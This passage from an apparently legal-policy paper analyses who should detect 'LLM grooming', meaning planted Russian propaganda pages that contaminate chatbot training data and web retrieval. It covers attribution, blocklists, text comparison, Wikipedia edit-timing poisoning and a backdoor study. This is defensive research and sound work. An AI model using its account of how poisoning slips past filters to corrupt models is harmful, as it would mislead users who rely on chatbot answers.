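A British prosecution for foreign interference would not require proof that Russia had ordered the story, but the jury would have to be sure that a particular person had published it, or helped to publish it, knowing it was false. A logo and a shared server identify a company but not the employee who uploaded the page. Case A therefore could not proceed unless investigators obtained messages, account records or a witness.

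A claim against Russia would stall on proving the link between the contractor and the state. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship. Other mines found in the area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, but the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The Court would probably also find shared servers and similar registration dates inconclusive. Russia has also not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so the victim would need a treaty that let it sue. Outside court, a government can decide for itself whether it has enough evidence, but if it takes countermeasures against a state that was not responsible, it breaks international law itself.

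### Sharing evidence and protecting secrets

Intelligence agencies, banks and technology companies hold most of the records of orders, contracts and payments that would connect a contractor to a state. Smith and colleagues propose letting vetted investigators search such records in a secure system without taking copies. A public attribution could then cite secret evidence without giving details. This might persuade allied governments, but a court couldn't weigh the evidence without seeing it.

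Some courts have procedures for secret evidence. British judges can hear it in closed session when someone challenges a sanctions listing, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the absent person's interests. The EU's General Court may, in limited circumstances, rely on security material that the applicant does not see. But English prosecutors cannot convict someone with evidence that they hide from the defence. These procedures therefore help most with sanctions, where the standard of proof is already lowest. They also make it harder for sanctioned people such as Jacques Baud to answer the case against them.

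Shared formats would be less controversial. STIX is a standard format for information about cyber threats, and DISARM is a catalogue of about 390 manipulation techniques. If VIGINUM and DFRLab recorded domains, servers and dates in the same format, other governments and AI companies could quickly compare them with their own records.

A shared format also needs a shared scale of confidence. "High confidence" means 60% to 79% on one of the scales that Smith and colleagues compare, and 80% to 100% on another. On the first scale, a 65% probability counts as high confidence, which would be enough to win an English civil claim but not to convict anyone. Investigators should also rate each link in the chain of attribution separately, so that strong evidence about TigerWeb does not make a weak claim about the Kremlin look stronger.

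Maristany de las Casas suggests that AI companies jointly maintain a list of state-attributed sources. They could do this quickly, though each entry would need published evidence and a way to appeal.

Other proposals would create a joint body to make attributions. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, proposed a global consortium for cyber-attacks that would exclude governments, so that no state could control its findings. Such a body could check VIGINUM's work on servers and archived pages, but would rarely see a secret contract. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which would pool EU and national expertise. Governments could share more intelligence with a body like this, though they might also press it to accuse a rival or spare a partner. France already partly separates technical investigation from public accusation.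 VIGINUM publishes technical findings, and a committee of government departments helps decide whether to denounce a campaign publicly. An international version could let independent experts confirm who runs a site and leave governments to defend any accusation against a state.

American cuts have made this cooperation more urgent. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence. The Trump administration argued that such units had threatened Americans' free speech.

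The United States supplied some of the best public evidence linking contractors to the Russian state. The FBI's affidavit on Doppelgänger, for example, quoted notes of meetings between the contractors and officials of the Presidential Administration. American agencies may still collect such material, but fewer units are responsible for analysing and publishing it, so less may reach courts and allies. European investigators can examine servers and archived pages without American help, but they would find it much harder to obtain records of what Russian officials told their contractors to do.

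## Who should have to detect contamination

To keep planted pages out of its chatbot's answers, a company has to recognise the pages, but it doesn't have to know what Russian officials told their contractors. This takes less proof but far more searching. A detection duty is a legal obligation to do that searching, whereas liability applies after harm has occurred. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act require some companies to assess and reduce risks, but neither settles who has to look for planted text.

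### The least-cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the sum of the harm accidents do and the expense of preventing them. The law should therefore place a loss on the "least-cost avoider", whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) developed this into a test for courts. Under Learned Hand's formula, a judge has to estimate whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, the judge asks only which party is best placed to make that estimate and act on it. This suits contamination, because nobody knows the probability of harm.

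The test rules out making users responsible for detection. If ten million people each spent a minute checking a chatbot's answer about the war, they would spend nearly 167,000 hours in total, while the provider could block the planted pages in an afternoon. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly when users have no practical control.

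But a party that can act cheaply also needs to know what to look for and have a reason to look. Several parties may each be able to prevent part of the loss, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a rule that spares any of them from the loss encourages that party to do too little. Knowledge is also divided among the parties. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while the customers who adapt a model are often smaller and less technically able.

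### State agencies and independent monitors

State agencies such as VIGINUM are best at recognising a campaign. They can combine technical evidence with intelligence, and a single published investigation can serve every AI company. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, opened a "situational awareness hub" in 2025 to turn its analysis into faster responses. But agencies do not routinely see training data or the pages a chatbot fetches. What they find also depends on which data they can easily get. In its March 2026 threat report, the EEAS (2026) traced 88% of the material it had recorded to X, partly because X's data are easier to obtain than other platforms'. An agency that mostly watches social media could miss a network of websites built for crawlers.

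An agency also has little reason to expose its own government's campaigns or an ally's, and a government could use the role to brand its critics as foreign agents. The listing of Jacques Baud shows how easily officials can move from targeting covert networks to targeting opinion.

Independent monitors, such as think tanks and universities, can accuse any government and can test chatbots cheaply in many languages. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found Russian state or state-linked media among the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian, and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. The group warns that a page's appearance in the saved search results does not prove that the model used it. GDI had a similar difficulty with Claude. One of the two ways Claude searched the web produced no citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of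 the answers.

Monitors can't make anyone remove a page, and a legal duty to detect contamination would make little sense for volunteers and charities. Monitors need access and money. Maristany de las Casas wants the European Commission to fund independent monitoring in real time. Public money is safer than commissions from AI companies, which might hire the monitors that find the least. Monitors can also do damage. If one wrongly calls a small news site a Russian proxy, the site could disappear from several chatbots.

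### Non-profit dataset keepers

Common Crawl looks like the least-cost avoider at first, because one deletion there would protect every developer who used the next release. The most detailed official advice for dataset keepers is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which it wrote with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want keepers of curated datasets to check regularly whether pages have changed, and to certify "to the best of their ability" that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate when they publish it. They advise Wikipedia to copy its pages in random order, or to freeze edits until volunteers have reviewed them. Without such measures, an attacker with well-timed edits could corrupt as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

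This advice doesn't suit a general crawl, and the NSA and its partners acknowledge that nobody trustworthy reviews the pages in one. Common Crawl adds about two billion pages a month. A person who spent one second on each page, without sleeping, would need more than 60 years to review a single release. Common Crawl could therefore certify its data only by guessing. It also gives the data away, so it can't pass the cost of a lawsuit on to customers.

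A strict duty to detect contamination could therefore close the archive. OpenAI and Google could still collect text with their own crawlers, but universities and small developers would lose their main source. Closing the archive would also make contamination harder to detect. DFRLab, for example, used its public index to count the Pravda articles that developers could have collected.

LAION, a German non-profit, set a better precedent. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION's public list of images included links to child abuse material. LAION withdrew the list, used data from child protection organisations to find the links, and released a cleaned version about eight months later. Common Crawl could accept reports from outside investigators and publish warnings alongside its data. Developers could then exclude the pages named in the warnings, and historians would still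 have the full archive.

*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) offers some support for placing the heavier duty on developers. In its simulation of a market in personal data, society gained most when the buyer was liable rather than the seller. But the result is only suggestive, because the simulated harm fell on people whose data companies traded, and that is quite different from the harm to a chatbot user who reads a planted story.

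### Hosts and registrars

Hosting companies and registrars see information that nobody else does, such as a customer's payment details and other domains. They can also cut off a site within minutes, which stops both crawling and retrieval. The EEAS wants governments to pressure these companies so that site operators waste time and money rebuilding.

A web host with millions of customers doesn't know what their pages claim, and a domain registrar can only suspend a whole domain, not one article. Both would lose more in a legal dispute than they earn from a typical customer, so a duty to look for propaganda would encourage them to drop anyone who attracted a complaint. Propaganda operators could also use a host in Russia, as the Pravda network's operators did from the start. It is more sensible to require hosts and registrars to check who their customers are and respond to well-documented reports.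 EU law already requires registrars to verify their customers' contact details.

### Developers and chatbot providers

Only the developer can search all of a model's training data, and removing a page before training costs far less than retraining the model afterwards. The developer is therefore the least-cost avoider (the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost) for what the model learns. For pages that a chatbot fetches, the least-cost avoider is the chatbot's provider, which has access to the question, the pages and the answer. The provider could notice, for example, that an answer about a captured village depends on three pages that appeared the day before on little-known sites.

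Developers' limited knowledge makes it hard for them to detect contamination. They can count copies of a text and compare addresses, but they usually can't tell who pays for a website. Hershkovitz notes that screening tools struggle with poisoned text designed to look valid, and that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions.

Providers also have more incentive to detect contamination in Case B, where they may have to compensate the injured reader, than in Case A, where nobody can sue over the false story about conscripts. A company that filters in secret could also remove honest reporting about itself, so it should have to publish its filtering criteria.

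The NSA and its partners advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data not to use it for now. If they followed this advice, most small developers would have to build on a model from one of the largest companies, and a planted page that got past that company's filters would affect every developer using its model.

### A shared list of sources

The most common proposal for closing the knowledge gap is a shared list of state-linked sites. Maristany de las Casas favours such a list and suggests building on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed. Providers would then block or label the listed sites. GDI also recommends a list that is updated as new sites appear, but considers it acceptable for a chatbot to cite a state-aligned site if it names the source and puts the claim in context.

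ChatGPT cited an RT article from an Azerbaijani website. The article appeared among verified sources, which made it look authoritative. A blocklist of RT's addresses would not have caught it, and adding the Azerbaijani site would also have blocked everything else published there.

Figures from the EEAS suggest that much of the material is not on any official list. The EEAS could link only 14% of the roughly 3,000 channels it saw most often in 2025 to a state, and it classed the rest only as "state-aligned". Most of its material came from social media, though, and chatbots may draw on a different mix. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that openly Russian outlets dominated the hostile sources in chatbots' answers, so a short list of well-known names could catch a good deal. But researchers can count only the sources they recognise, and they may miss uncredited reposts.

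An invented example shows what happens when the list grows. A chatbot fetches a million pages about Ukraine in a month, and 20,000 of them carry articles that the list is meant to block. Listed sites host 12,000 of these, and the other 8,000 are reposts elsewhere. The listed sites also supply 3,000 harmless pages, such as football results. If the provider added 500 sites that have each reposted at least one article, it would block 6,000 of the reposts but also 54,000 other pages. It could instead keep the short list and use software that compares each page with the wording of known articles. The software would find 5,000 of the reposts but wrongly block 200 news reports that quote RT at length.

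| Method | Target pages blocked | Target pages missed | Other pages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 12,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Short list plus reposting sites | 18,000 | 2,000 | 57,000 |
| Short list plus text comparison | 17,000 | 3,000 | 3,200 |

The longer list catches 90% of the target pages, but about three-quarters of everything it blocks is unrelated. Text comparison catches nearly as many target pages and blocks far fewer unrelated ones, so companies should share known articles as well as addresses. Simple versions of the software would still miss translated or reworded articles. Blocking may also fail to remove the claim itself, as seemed to happen in GDI's small trial.

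### The EU's call for cooperation

Bertuzzi (2026), in *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*, reported that on 15 April the EU official Chiara Zannini called on developers to work together to identify LLM grooming. Bertuzzi linked the call to a new report that Russia and China were increasingly using AI for information manipulation, including polluting training data. That report was very probably the EEAS threat report from the previous month.

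That report gives a good reason to look for grooming, but little evidence that grooming works. Incidents involving AI rose from 41 in 2024 to 147 in 2025, but most of the examples are of people using AI to write, translate or spread propaganda. The main text says only that the Pravda network is "suspected" of grooming models, though Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, presents grooming as an established fact in the foreword.

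AI companies have said little in public about how they look for planted text. OpenAI, Mistral and Google did not describe their detection methods when they replied to outside audits. The Allen Institute for AI does publish its filters. The NSA and its partners would like developers to describe their filtering and provide evidence that it works, such as test results.

Developers have a legal reason not to disclose contamination they find. If a developer announces that it has found planted medical advice in its training data, the next injured user can use the announcement to prove that the developer knew of the danger. Competitors that agree to block a publisher may also break competition law. A useful duty to detect contamination would have to address both problems.

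### Best efforts or a fixed standard

The simplest design would require developers to make a reasonable effort to detect contamination. The NSA and its partners similarly call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" because researchers are still working out how to do it at the scale of the web. A company could then adopt better methods as they appeared. But the company would also be the first judge of its own effort, and a regulator with a small staff would struggle to prove it wrong.

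A fixed standard is easier to enforce. It might require every large developer to exclude listed networks, remove duplicates and test its models in ten languages. But attackers could read the standard too, and companies might do no more than it required.

It could also go out of date quickly, as the joint guidance shows. The agencies suggested adding clean data until it outnumbered the poisoned examples. Later the same year, Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment cast doubt on that advice, because the extra clean text that larger models trained on did not protect them. The agencies also distrusted ad hoc choices of which domains to believe, and preferred material that appears on many websites. But the Pravda network can put one story on more than 150 sites, so a rule that counted websites would favour it. The rule would have to count independent publishers, which again requires someone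 to know who owns each site.

### Protected reporting

Cybersecurity offers a way to make companies more open. Since 1999, American industries have set up information sharing and analysis centres, in which competitors warn each other about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the threat data they shared, and largely barred regulators from using the data against them. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025. Similarly, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, and the US aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reported it within ten days.

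The law could require an AI company to report planted pages to a joint centre within a few days, listing the addresses, dates and languages involved. The report could not be used against the company as an admission, but reporting would not excuse the harm. The reader in Case B, for example, could still sue using the chatbot's records. The centre could use STIX, the format in which the EEAS already records its incidents.

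The comparison with cybersecurity has limits. Banks seldom disagree about whether a program that steals passwords is harmful, but they might well disagree about a website that blames NATO for the war. The centre should therefore accept evidence of deceptive behaviour and leave out mere opinions. It should also tell site owners what it has shared about them, once doing so would no longer help an attacker.

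### Sharing the cost

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) looks at American funds that pay for harm when causes are hard to prove. Under the Superfund law, companies that helped pollute a site pay to clean it up, and it is up to each company to show that its share should be smaller. The national vaccine injury fund pays about 60% of its awards through settlements, without the government finding that a vaccine caused the injury.

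A similar levy on large developers could compensate people like the reader in Case B when nobody can trace the planted material to its source. It could also pay for independent monitors and for Common Crawl's warnings, so the work would get done without the non-profits having to fund it. The Superfund comparison is imperfect because the developers did not plant the material, but they profit from the web text that contains it, so a modest levy is fair. The amount should fall when independent tests show that a company's chatbot handles planted material well, because a flat levy would give a careless company no reason to improve.

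### States attribute and companies filter

The most convincing design divides the work according to what each party knows. State agencies would publish evidence about who runs a network. Developers and providers would have to consider that evidence, decide whether to exclude, label or keep the network's pages, and explain their decision. Monitors could submit evidence on the same terms, which would help cover campaigns by friendly governments. They could also test whether the companies' measures worked.

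Companies must remain free to reject a notice, or officials would in effect choose what models learn. In the United States, even informal threats from officials could be unlawful, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that the government may not coerce companies into suppressing other people's speech.

In Case A, the accused government could send its denial and the addresses of the planted pages to the joint centre on the first day. Chatbot providers could check whether an independent source had confirmed the story and add a warning the same afternoon. Developers could leave the pages out of their next training run. If an agency later identified the contractor, developers could search their records for the contractor's other sites.

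Unnoticed campaigns and most backdoors would still get through. Hershkovitz therefore advises agencies that rely on AI to assume that some poisoning will occur and to practise making decisions when a model's answers are plausible but unreliable.
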